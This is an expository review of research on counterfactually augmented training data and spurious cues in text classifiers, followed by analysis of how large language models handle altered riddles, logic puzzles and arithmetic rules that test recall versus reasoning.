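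The proportion of edited reviews also matters, as the cue explanation predicts. When Kaushik and colleagues added the 1,707 edited reviews to 19,000 originals, the support vector machine scored only 76.2% on edited reviews and naive Bayes 48.4%. In the made-up example where 80% of original "horror" reviews are negative, this mixture lowers that share only to about 75%, compared with 50% for an equal mixture, so a classifier that counts words would still learn the cue. BERT reached 93.9% with the same mixture, which fits the finding by Tu and colleagues that pretrained models can learn from a small share of counterexamples.

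But a support vector machine trained only on edited reviews scored 91.2% on them, higher than one trained on both original and edited reviews. A model can evidently do well on this test by learning the editors' habits, so the out-of-domain results are more informative. The next table shows the gain, in percentage points, from training on CAD instead of the same number of original reviews. The first test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and Kaushik and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers in their later paper.

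| Classifier | Test sets | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Unequal | +2.4 | +5.3 | +5.8 |
| Support vector machine | Equal | +4.8 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| Naive Bayes | Unequal | +15.7 | +9.3 | +12.1 |
| Naive Bayes | Equal | +4.3 | +8.7 | +4.0 |
| BERT | Unequal | +5.1 | +3.6 | +4.1 |
| BERT | Equal | +3.3 | +10.2 | +2.3 |

Every model that appears in both comparisons improved, but the size of the gain depends a good deal on the mix of labels. Naive Bayes gained 15.7 points on the first Amazon set and 4.3 on the second. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from a change in how readily it predicts "positive". ELMo, which appears only in the first comparison, gained 5.2 points on Yelp but lost 0.7 on Amazon.

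It is also unclear why breaking the genre cue would help on the Amazon test reviews, which cover products such as appliances, gift cards and software and probably rarely mention horror. CAD may help there because editors insert many plain words of praise and complaint, such as "great" and "bad", which mean the same for any product. A model would benefit from more training on these words even if it had never relied on genre.

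### Automatic style transfer

Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether a program could replace the human editors. They reversed the sentiment of the training reviews using four style-transfer methods published between 2017 and 2020, which automatically rewrite a text to change one property while keeping its content. They then trained four classifiers on the original and rewritten reviews together.

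Human edits gave the best results in every comparison. BERT scored 83.3% on Amazon with human edits, 80.0% with original reviews only, and between 61.8% and 78.4% with the automatic rewrites. In Kaushik and colleagues' figures, the automatic rewrites did better than the same amount of original data in eight of 48 comparisons (four methods, four classifiers and three test sets), and six of those eight were on Twitter. This doesn't support their statement that the rewrites often gave better out-of-domain results.

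The comparison suggests that human editing adds something, but it doesn't show what. A poor rewrite may leave the sentiment unchanged, which puts a wrong label into the training data, or it may change the genre along with the opinion, which leaves the spurious cue intact. Both would lower accuracy, but only the second involves spurious cues. Newer language models write more fluently, but Wang and colleagues found that the models' edits of film-review sentences still often fail to reverse the sentiment.

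### Natural language inference and question answering

Kaushik's data for natural language inference (NLI) passed the first test. With 8,300 training pairs, replacing ordinary pairs with counterfactually augmented data (CAD) raised BERT's accuracy on revised premises from 44.6% to 64.6% and on revised hypotheses from 66.1% to 69.6%. Accuracy on original pairs fell from 77.8% to 73.5%.

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa separately on 8,300 pairs of counterfactually augmented data (CAD), on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on only the 1,700 original pairs that workers had edited to create the CAD. On MNLI, their out-of-domain test, training on CAD gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals, but no better than training on the ordinary pairs.

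One possible reason is that an edited example repeats most of its original, so it adds less variety than a new example. The ordinary pairs contained 60,200 different four-word sequences, the counterfactually augmented data 42,500 and the originals 21,500. Any benefit from making the cues less predictive would have to outweigh this loss of variety.

MNLI may also be a poor test of that benefit. Its hypotheses were collected in much the same way as SNLI's, so the same cues probably still predict the label, and a model that stops using them loses useful information. Kaushik and colleagues illustrate the general point with an association between genre and sentiment in book reviews, which may fail for kitchen appliances but hold for audiobooks. The result on MNLI is therefore a good reason not to pay for edited training data, but only weak evidence about why models fail on revised premises.

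Huang and colleagues also included a more telling test, in which the cue misleads. It adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis. The phrase doesn't change whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, but it contains "not", which models associate with contradiction. RoBERTa did worse on these pairs after training on CAD than after training on ordinary pairs, or even on just the 1,700 originals. Adding 6,600 edited pairs had apparently made the model rely more on "not", although the edits should have made it rely on the word less.

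*More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) studied yes/no questions about a passage. Workers changed up to four words of a question to flip its answer, which turned about 4,000 questions into 17,000. On two of three test sets, models trained on 3,700 unrelated questions did as well as models trained on 3,700 questions that came in groups of up to four versions.

Edited questions did help when they were cheaper. If an edit costs a fraction r of a new question, a group of c versions costs

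1 + (c − 1) · r

If an edit costs a third as much as a new question, a question and three edits of it cost as much as two new questions, so a budget for 1,500 separate questions buys 3,000 in groups of four. At roughly that ratio, training on the groups was about 10% more effective on expert-edited questions and 5% more effective on questions from another dataset. Edits were worth buying up to a ratio of about 0.6. The one-third ratio is an estimate, because the researchers paid 20 cents per edited question but didn't know the original cost of a new one and assumed it was 60 cents. Other researchers have reported that an edit costs about the same as a new example. Also, a gain from having twice as many questions isn't evidence about what caused the original failure.

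### When the edits create a new cue

CAD can improve a model's performance on data from new sources while lowering it on data from the training source. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, trained BERT to detect sentiment, sexism and hate speech, and replaced up to half of the original training data with edited examples. They report macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each class equal weight. On data from the training source, CAD lowered the score for all three tasks, including from 0.84 to 0.81 for sexism. On data from other sources, it raised the score from 0.83 to 0.85 for sentiment, from 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech and from 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism.

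To see what had changed, Sen and colleagues listed the words with the largest weights in a simpler word-counting classifier. The classifier gave "football" a high weight as a sign of sexism when trained on the original posts, but gave more weight to gendered words when trained on CAD. The researchers count gendered words as core features of sexism, but a post can mention women without being sexist.

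The edits explain why the classifier learned this. All of them turned sexist posts into acceptable ones, and 79% changed a gendered word. In one, "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport". A model can learn from such pairs that mentioning women makes a post sexist.

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) then tested the models on posts that all contained gendered words. CAD raised BERT's macro F1 from 0.57 to 0.65 and cut the share of sexist posts it missed from 0.64 to 0.33. But the share of harmless posts it flagged rose from 0.16 to 0.37. Sexist posts made up half of the training set with edits and 44% of the original data, so BERT may also have become more likely to label any post sexist.

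In one hate speech test, training BERT on edited examples cut its false alarm rate from 0.24 to 0.08. More than half of the hate-speech edits had changed emotional words, and BERT stopped flagging sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". When the edits changed only the words that name a group, the rate was high again, but mixing these edits with other kinds lowered it without reducing F1. BERT seems to have learned whatever the editors tended to change, whether or not it should have.

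### How editing one relevant feature hides the others

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how edits can do harm even when every label is right. In its example, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is entailed. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", and the label becomes contradiction. Every other word now appears once with each label, so a word-counting model would give all of those words zero weight, including "two", even though changing "two" to "three" would also make the hypothesis false. Training only on edited verbs therefore gives a model no incentive to use the number.

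They make the argument precise with a linear model. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has relevant features and spurious ones:

x_r = yμ_r + noise and x_s = yμ_s + noise

The vectors μ_r and μ_s describe how strongly the features go with the label. Let both have length 1 and let all the noise have variance 1. Least squares then gives the weights

- μ_r/3 and μ_s/3 without edits, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two kinds of feature;
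- μ_r/2 and 0 if the editor changes all the relevant features and leaves the spurious ones alone, which is the ideal model.

Suppose the editor changes only some of the relevant features, with mean μ_r1. Let m = ‖μ_r1‖², the share of the relevant signal that the edits cover. The edited features get the weights μ_r1/(1 + m), and all other features get zero, including the relevant ones that the editor did not change.

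Joshi and He compare each model's output with that of the ideal model, on test data where the spurious features are pure noise. The average squared difference is 1/6 for the model trained without edits. They prove that incomplete edits do worse than this if

m < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767

This threshold appears to be too high. The proof treats the edited and unedited relevant features as uncorrelated in the test data, but they are correlated because both depend on y. With that term included, the average squared difference for incomplete edits is

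(1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

which is greater than 1/6 only when m is below 1/2. The conclusion survives in a weaker form: edits that cover less than half of the relevant signal are worse than no edits.

Joshi and He don't calculate the percentage of labels each classifier gets right, but it follows from the assumptions in their model. "New domain" means that the spurious features are noise, and "edited" means that the test examples have the same kind of edit as the training examples.

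| Share of signal edited (m) | Trained without edits: original | Trained without edits: new domain | Trained without edits: edited | Trained with edits: all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 92.1 | 76.0 | 14.4 | 69.1 |
| 0.50 | 92.1 | 76.0 | 24.0 | 76.0 |
| 0.75 | 92.1 | 76.0 | 36.2 | 80.7 |
| 1.00 | 92.1 | 76.0 | 50.0 | 84.1 |

In the first row, training with edits raises accuracy on edited examples by almost 55 points and lowers it on the new domain by 7 points. A single cause can therefore make a model do well on edited examples and poorly on a new domain, as seems to have happened in NLI. The table greatly exaggerates the drop in accuracy on original examples, since BERT lost only 1.7 points on film reviews. Real editors vary in which features they change, so few relevant features go entirely unedited.

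### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

Joshi and He tested the argument on real edits. They sorted Kaushik's NLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals plus 700 edits of a single type. They trained the comparison model on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives accuracy on each type of edit, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number or quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
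|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

The model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on insertions but 55.0% on changes of negation, where the model trained on ordinary data scored 69.3%. The negation test has just 80 examples, so the difference amounts to about 11 of them. The losses on larger tests are more convincing. For example, on 406 examples with replaced words, the model trained on insertions scored 7.4 points below the one trained on ordinary data. Training on phrase replacements transferred best to other types of edit, probably because this type is broad enough to cover much of what the others do.

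These losses depend on edits making up half of a small training set. When Joshi and He used 7,000 examples, 10% of them edits, the losses on other types mostly disappeared, and the insertion model and the comparison model both scored 77.3% on negation. In question answering, where edits were about 7% of the training data, training on one type of edit usually helped with the others. For example, replacing single words in some training questions raised accuracy on changes of quantity from 61.0% to 70.8%. Training on one kind of edit can therefore make a model neglect other relevant features, but incomplete edits don't always have this effect.

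Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit. Similarly, Howard and colleagues found that their machine-written edits, which change more of the text, improved sentiment classifiers more than minimal automatic edits did.

More edits of the same kinds helped less. On MNLI, CAD was better than ordinary data only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. With the full set, BERT scored about the same after CAD (60.2%) as after ordinary pairs (59.7%), while RoBERTa scored lower after CAD (70.0%) than after ordinary pairs (73.8%). Joshi and He suggest that a better pretrained model can already learn from the rare, varied examples in ordinary data, so it gains less from edits and is still harmed by their lack of variety.

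They also found the probable reason for RoBERTa's trouble with "and false is not true". Among pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, a larger share were contradictions in the CAD than in the original data. The revised hypotheses must be the cause, because when workers revised only the premise, the same hypothesis appeared with every label. When Kaushik's workers turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction, "no" was among the words they inserted most often. On the pairs with the added phrase, RoBERTa's accuracy was 57.5% after training on ordinary data and 49.6% after training on CAD. On natural MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, it was 63.3% and 55.7%, respectively.

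The edits also strengthened the word-overlap cue. Among pairs where more than 90% of the hypothesis's words came from the premise, the label was entailment more often in the CAD than in the original data. Whether the stronger cue affected the model is unknown, because RoBERTa scored below 10% on the misleading HANS pairs with either kind of training, and its score could not have fallen much further.

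### Using the pairs instead of shuffling them

Ordinary training shuffles the examples, so the network never learns which edited review belongs to which original. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, add a penalty that uses this information. Let x_i be the list of numbers that represents the original, x_j the list for its edited version, and g_i the gradient of the network's output at x_i, which is the direction in which the output rises fastest. The penalty is

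1 − (g_i · ĝ_i) / (‖g_i‖ ‖ĝ_i‖), where ĝ_i = x_j − x_i

The penalty is zero when the gradient points exactly from the original to the edit. If the editor reversed the opinion and left the genre alone, that direction contains no change of genre, so the penalty discourages the network from responding to genre at that input.

As a control, Teney and colleagues applied the penalty to random pairs of examples. All figures are percentage accuracies from simple models without large-scale pretraining.

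| Training | IMDb: original | IMDb: edited | Yelp | SNLI: original | SNLI: edited | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 82.6 | 55.3 | 82.8 | 42.0 | 59.0 | 46.0 |
| CAD | 82.0 | 88.7 | 87.4 | 39.1 | 57.8 | 42.4 |
| CAD with the penalty | 83.8 | 91.2 | 88.8 | 44.4 | 61.2 | 46.8 |
| CAD with the penalty, random pairs | 49.2 | 52.0 | 57.4 | 40.4 | 58.6 | 45.7 |

The penalty improved on plain CAD in every case. On MNLI, however, a control that used random pairs produced 3.3 of the 4.4 points gained, so most of that gain has little to do with what the editors changed. On film reviews, the model did no better than guessing when trained with random pairs. The wrong directions therefore do damage, but a comparison with a model that is only guessing can't be used to measure how much the right directions contribute.

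The cleanest evidence comes from photographs in which a program had painted out one object. Training on these altered photographs raised the score for recognising the remaining objects from 58.1 to 64.0. The score was 65.2 with the penalty and 63.9 with the same penalty applied to random pairs, so the pairing itself added about one point.

Gradient supervision could also make incomplete edits more harmful. When an editor has changed only the verb, the penalty discourages the network from responding to the number of children as well as to genre. *PairCFR* (2024) instead uses the pairs for contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to examples with the same label and dissimilar ones to examples with different labels.

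### Counterfactual invariance and causal direction

Researchers can also explicitly require the model to ignore genre. A model f is counterfactually invariant to genre if f(x) = f(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in genre. Joshi and He cite 2021 work by Veitch and colleagues, who used ideas from causality to learn invariant predictors. Few datasets contain pairs that differ only in genre, so researchers may have to penalise departures from a statistical pattern that an invariant model would show on ordinary data. The right pattern depends on whether the label or the text came first.

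Suppose the label came first, because reviewers formed an opinion and then wrote it down. They liked 80 of 100 romances and 20 of 100 horror films (made-up figures). A model that reads opinions perfectly will call 80% of the romance reviews positive and 20% of the horror reviews. A penalty that demanded equal shares for the two genres would punish it for being right. The correct demand is that the model treat the genres alike among reviews with the same label:

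f(x) is independent of genre, given y

Now suppose the text came first and other people labelled it. Half of the reviews in each genre praise the film, but the labellers dislike horror and mark 10 of the 50 favourable horror reviews as negative. A model that goes only by the text calls half of each genre positive, so here equal shares are correct:

f(x) is independent of genre

Among the reviews labelled negative, the model classifies 10 of the 60 horror reviews as positive, but none of the 50 romance reviews. A penalty that compared reviews with the same label would push the model towards the labellers' prejudice.

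Researchers sometimes have to know how an association arose as well as its direction. In the causal version of Kaushik's model, a hidden common cause links genre to the opinion expressed in the text, so an invariant model need not show either pattern. Pairs written by human editors avoid this difficulty because the editor decides case by case what to hold fixed, but they depend on the editor changing enough of the relevant features.

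### What a repair can establish

Training on edited reviews is most informative for the support vector machine, because its weights are readable. After training on original and edited reviews together, it no longer gave "horror" a large weight, and its failure on edited reviews largely disappeared. The cue explanation predicts both changes.

At least two other explanations could account for BERT's success. BERT may have learned how crowd workers reverse a review, or its decision boundary may have been slightly out of place and the edited reviews supplied examples close to where the boundary should be. Gardner's experts edited the same 488 test reviews as the crowd workers, so their edits can be used to check the first explanation. If BERT learned only the crowd workers' habits, it should improve much less on the experts' edits.

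A stricter experiment would vary only the suspected cause. Editors would reverse the opinion in every training review and write two versions. One would keep the genre, and the other would change it too, so that "horror" still appeared in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones. Both sets would contain the same changes of opinion and equally many examples near the boundary, but only the first would remove the link between genre and opinion. If BERT failed because it relied on that link, training on the first set should reduce its failures much more than training on the second. If both sets worked equally well, the link could not have been the main cause.

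If training on edited examples doesn't fix a model's failures, the suspected cue may still be the cause, because the edits may have left it in place or made it stronger. For example, RoBERTa got worse at handling misleading negation words after training on counterfactually augmented data (CAD). We would expect this if the model relied on those words and the editors had added more of them to contradictions.

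## Finding the cause when the system is a large language model

Kaushik and colleagues could look for the cause of a failure in the training data, then have people edit the data and retrain the model. Outside researchers can't do this with a large language model such as GPT-5 or Claude. Its training text is vast and mostly undisclosed, and the model learned many tasks from it at once, so there is no single labelled training set to search for cues.

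Recall of a familiar answer, one candidate cause, also matters more in large language models. Famous riddles appear on many websites, usually with their solutions, so a language model can learn the answer to a riddle without being able to work it out. When someone alters the riddle so that a different answer is correct, the model may still give the answer it learned. Recall produces undersensitivity, as a spurious cue does, but the model has learned one answer to one problem rather than a general association between a cue and a label.

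In 2023, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models familiar tasks with one convention changed, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10. The models retained some ability but did clearly worse than on the familiar versions. Later studies have mostly asked the question in that paper's title, *Reasoning or Reciting?* In 2024, *GSM-Symbolic* changed the details of school mathematics problems and argued that models may be matching problems to their training data. Newer models can do much better when told what has changed. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) altered the rules of arithmetic and stated the new rule in the question, and GPT-5 answered 83.7% correctly without worked examples.

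### What exposure to the test questions can do

Data contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. To measure its effect, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated models in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then gave both the test.

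On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the effect of contamination depended on the training method. When Chen and colleagues trained the copies to reproduce given answers, the uncontaminated copy scored 19.7% and the contaminated one 79.0%. When they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model if its own written solution reaches the right final answer, the scores were 91.7% and 91.9%.

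The 59-point gap shows that a model can memorise a test, but it probably overstates how much contamination raises ordinary scores. Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.4% before the extra training, so training it to reproduce given answers lowered even the contaminated copy's score. The tiny gap under reinforcement learning doesn't rule out that recall contributed to the 92%. If the test questions were already in Qwen2.5's original training data, training on them again would add little.

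### Reading the wrong answers to one altered riddle

In a well-known riddle, you are trapped in a room with three doors. The first leads to a fire, the second to an assassin, and the third to a lion that last ate three years ago. The third door is the safest because the lion must be dead. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes two details. The first door now leads to "a room of nothing", and the lion last ate three days ago, so the first door is the safest.

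The answers in this table are invented, but they show what different mistakes would suggest.

| Answer to the altered riddle | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The first door, because nothing there can hurt you | None needed: the answer is correct |
| The third door, because the lion has starved to death | Recall |
| The third door, because a hungry lion is too slow to catch you | Weak reasoning |
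| The second door, because the assassin is only waiting | A habit of looking for a trick |
| The third door, assuming you meant three years | A charitable guess that the user mistyped |

Three of the four mistakes lead to the same door, so scoring only the chosen door can't distinguish them. The model's stated reason is more informative. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) report a case where the choice was between fires, trained shooters and lions that hadn't eaten in three days. One model chose the lions and explained that they would be dead or extremely weak. Three days without food doesn't kill a lion, so a model probably wouldn't say this unless it was following the original riddle.

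Riddles with open answers give better evidence than riddles that offer a choice of three doors, because a random guess among three doors will match the original riddle's answer a third of the time. In one open-answer riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and take one each. The solution is that they are a grandfather, a father and a son. Fascendini and colleagues changed the catch to four fish, so there are now four people. A model is unlikely to answer "grandfather, father and son" by chance, and that answer is wrong for the new version because it leaves one fish over.

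The four explanations for the mistakes make different predictions, which researchers can test with different controls.

| Explanation | Prediction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Errors repeat the original answer, especially for famous problems | Check whether the model can complete the original from its opening words |
| Habit triggered by the format | The model finds tricks even in riddles that have no original | Write new questions in the style of a riddle |
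| Charitable guess | The old answer becomes rarer when the user confirms the wording | State that the wording is deliberate, or ask the model to restate the question |
| Plain difficulty | People struggle too, and so do models on equally hard problems with no familiar original | Test people, and match the difficulty of familiar and new problems |

### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the plain answer became correct. They asked nine models all 60 questions, ten times each, and requested one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. None of the models used extended reasoning, in which a model writes a long solution before it answers. A language model graded the responses, and its grades closely matched a person's on a sample of 240. The researchers also gave six of the questions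 to each of 100 adults at Princeton University.

To test which riddles each model had memorized, the models were given the first 40% of the words of each original and prompted to continue word for word. The table shows how many of the 30 riddles each model completed almost exactly, and its accuracy on both versions.

| | Originals completed | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
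| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

These percentages are unadjusted. After adjusting for differences between riddles, the researchers' statistical estimates for the altered riddles are 30.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

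Plain difficulty can't explain these results. People found the altered riddles much easier than the originals, but every model did worse on them. The three models that could complete the fewest original riddles were also the worst at solving them, yet they beat five of the other six models on the altered versions. If the altered riddles were simply hard, weaker models shouldn't have this advantage.

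Recall explains the pattern better. The more accurately a model could complete the original riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong. A one-standard-deviation increase in completion accuracy cut the odds of a correct answer by 24%, which would lower a score of 50% to about 43%. The effect is modest, but the completion test may miss some of what a model has memorized. For example, Qwen3.5 reproduced only one riddle almost exactly but closely paraphrased many others.

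However, having learned the original riddle is evidently not enough to make a model fail on the altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same share of the originals and solved nearly all of them, but Gemini scored 51 points higher on the altered riddles. Gemini must have learned most of the old answers without being misled by them, and the study doesn't explain how.

Fascendini and colleagues classified 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles as "inventive", meaning that the answer relied on a trick where none was needed. That category includes both remembered answers to the original riddles and new tricks, so the figure doesn't separate recall from a habit triggered by the riddle format. The researchers have published their data, so someone could count how many of the errors repeat the original answer.

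The human scores show that the altered riddles are easy, but not that people resist recall better than models do. Only half of the participants' answers to the original riddles were right, and 57.6% of their errors came from taking the question literally, which is the opposite of the models' mistake. Most participants therefore probably didn't know the riddles and had no answers to recall. The researchers also excluded the eight answers from people who did know them. To compare how well people and models resist recall, researchers would need participants who know the originals well.

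Some of the altered questions are also strange. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Monday, and the model has to explain how this is possible. A reader might suspect a trick or a typo. Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar objection, that expecting a trick is rational if questions that look like riddles nearly always need one. They reply that the model still isn't checking what the question requires. That is a fair criticism of the models, but if the objection is right, the cause would be ordinary training, which usually teaches a model associations that hold in nearly all of its data.

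### Altered logic puzzles

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, with answers that differ from the originals. They report that models solve the originals almost perfectly but do worse than people on the variants. Of six commercial models from 2025 or earlier, OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the variants (59.7%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (58.4%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (54.4%), while GPT-4o scored lowest (29.5%). Five smaller open models scored between 22.1% (Mistral 7B) and 49.7% (Qwen2.5 7B).

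They attribute most of the errors to recall and needless elaboration, but their detailed analysis doesn't measure this. It sorts the steps of a solution into categories such as insufficient evidence, unsupported assumption and failure to eliminate a candidate, none of which records whether the model gave the original puzzle's answer.

Individual puzzles show why such a count would be useful. In one variant, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and all of them "randomly pick the clockwise direction" and start walking. They all walk the same way round, so the probability of a collision is zero. In the familiar version, each ant picks its own direction at random. The ants avoid each other in only two of the eight equally likely combinations, those where they all pick the same direction, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered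 3/4 to the variant.

One of them explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". This charitable guess is sensible, because a direction that the question has already fixed can't be picked at random. The other two didn't comment on the wording and treated each ant as choosing between two directions. They may have recalled the solution or made the same correction without stating it.

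Other variants may be harder than the originals. In a familiar riddle, a dog crosses a river that has no bridge and stays dry because the river is frozen. In the variant, the day is hot and heavy rain is falling, yet the dog crosses without getting any fur wet. The expected answer is that the dog is bald. Answering "the river is frozen" would suggest that the model is recalling the original riddle, because hot weather rules out ice. But the researchers wanted their variants to be trivial, and this one takes some invention to solve.

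Other errors don't look like recall. In a variant of the puzzle about measuring water with jugs, one jug already contains the required four litres, so the man needs no pours. The researchers use "1" as an example of a wrong answer to illustrate their grading. The standard puzzle takes several pours, so "1" can't be its remembered solution.

The researchers also tried a prompt that told models to read the problem twice, not to use memorised solutions, and not to assume a standard interpretation unless the problem stated one. The five open models gained between 4.7 and 10.1 points. Such small gains suggest that either recall and charitable guesses didn't cause most of the errors, or the models couldn't stop recalling solutions and guessing when told to. The prompt also asked models to check their answer at the end, which could have reduced errors of any kind.

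### Altered rules of arithmetic

Arithmetic makes it easier to recognise an answer that comes from the ordinary rule. Suppose a model is told that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, and is then asked for 10 − 2 × 3. Under the new rule, the answer is 8 × 3 = 24. A model that answers 4 has used the ordinary rule, while one that answers 22 has probably applied the new rule but miscalculated.

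A question with a contrary-to-fact premise also works as an edited example, because adding the new rule changes the correct answer. Chen and colleagues produced such questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro replace the central rule in each problem with a false one, and counted an answer as right only if the model had applied the false rule. They tested two Qwen2.5 models trained with reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics. The accuracy of the 7-billion-weight model fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and that of the 3-billion-weight model from 64.2% to 36.0%.

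Faulty questions explain little of this. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% solvable. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recite instead of reasoning. Their example is a problem that changes the order of operations, where the model used the ordinary order anyway. One case shows that recitation happens, but not how many of the errors it explains. The altered problems also came from only some of the originals, so the two scores are not based on exactly matching sets of problems.

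The questions in *MATHEMAGIC* are simpler. O'Brien and colleagues took single calculations from GSM8K solutions and applied one of nine changes, such as making "+" mean multiplication, reversing the digits of every number or adding a constant to the result. A program generates new questions for each test, so a model can't have memorised them. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy with and without the rule stated, and with and without worked examples.

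| | No examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rule not stated | 19.8% | 87.2% |
| Rule stated | 83.7% | 96.4% |

The 19.8% that GPT-5 scored with neither the rule nor any examples is a useful baseline, because nothing in the prompt showed that the rules had changed. Ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to about 20% of the questions, so a model that always used it would score about the same. With the rule stated, GPT-5 got 16.3% of the questions wrong. Even if every one of those errors was the ordinary answer, GPT-5 fell back on ordinary arithmetic in only about a fifth of the questions where ordinary arithmetic gives a wrong answer.

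Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.5% when O'Brien and colleagues stated the rule without examples, while a tuned version of the same model scored 41.2% in tests by Chen and colleagues. Problem length may explain much of the difference. If a model applies an altered rule correctly 64% of the time, it will get two independent applications both right only about 41% of the time. A model can therefore score low on long problems without being any more likely to recall.

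O'Brien and colleagues found that when models had to work out the rule from examples alone, they tended to revert to standard arithmetic if they had few examples. With more examples, they more often tried to apply the new rule and got it wrong. Both kinds of error can evidently contribute to the same test score, in proportions that depend on how much information the model has.

Extra training on mathematics may strengthen the tendency to revert to ordinary arithmetic. With 64 examples and no stated rule, the general version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.7%, while the version specialised for mathematics scored 20.4%, almost exactly the score that ordinary arithmetic would give. But the specialised model may also be worse at learning from examples in a prompt, which would have the same effect.

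### New problems that are also harder

*Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) tested recall with problems about finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed set of states, and accepts or rejects the string. The model had to design an automaton that accepts exactly the strings that fit a description.

The researchers collected 90 problems whose solutions are available online and made 180 new ones, 60 by hand and 120 with a program. They searched websites and textbooks for copies of the new problems, which reduces the risk of contamination but can't rule it out. All three models answered every definition question correctly, so they could define an automaton. The table shows how often they designed a correct one.

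| Model | Public problems | New problems | New problems, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% | 16.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.5% | 59.1% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.3% | 23.3% |

An example from Shelat and colleagues suggests that the gap between public and new problems does not isolate a failure to combine familiar ideas in new ways, although they argue that it does. All three models could design a machine that accepts strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last letter is "a", but all three failed when the "a" had to be fourth from the end and "bb" could not come before any "a". The smallest correct machine has 8 states for the public problem and 17 for the new one. That difference moves the problem from medium to hard on the researchers' own scale for generated problems, although they call the change in position minor and point out that the new problem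 adds just one constraint.

The results of giving hints also suggest that difficulty was the cause. After a wrong answer, the model was first shown strings that its machine handled wrongly, then told which stage of its work was faulty, and finally told the exact error. A model that had merely recalled the wrong machine should have been able to start again once it knew that the machine was wrong. This may have happened on the easy problems, where the first hint corrected 57% to 85% of the failures. But on the difficult ones, 39% to 54% remained unsolved after all the hints.

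A better test of recall would pair each public problem with a new one that needs a machine of the same size. If models still did much worse on the new problems, difficulty would be a poor explanation for the gap.

### How often the original answer survives

Thatikonda and colleagues recorded how often a model repeated the original answer after a symbolic edit changed the correct one. They tested seven open models with 1 to 27 billion weights, much smaller than the leading commercial systems. On FOLIO, Llama 3 8B repeated the original answer most often, at 42.0%, compared with 15.9% for Qwen3-4B. On the ordering problems, the share ranged from 3.4% to 24.0%.

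The researchers tested whether each rate was above 10%. This threshold is too low for FOLIO, where the answer can be true, false or uncertain, because a model that guessed at random would repeat the original answer on one third of the altered problems. With about 69 problems, even Llama's 42.0% isn't clearly above one third.

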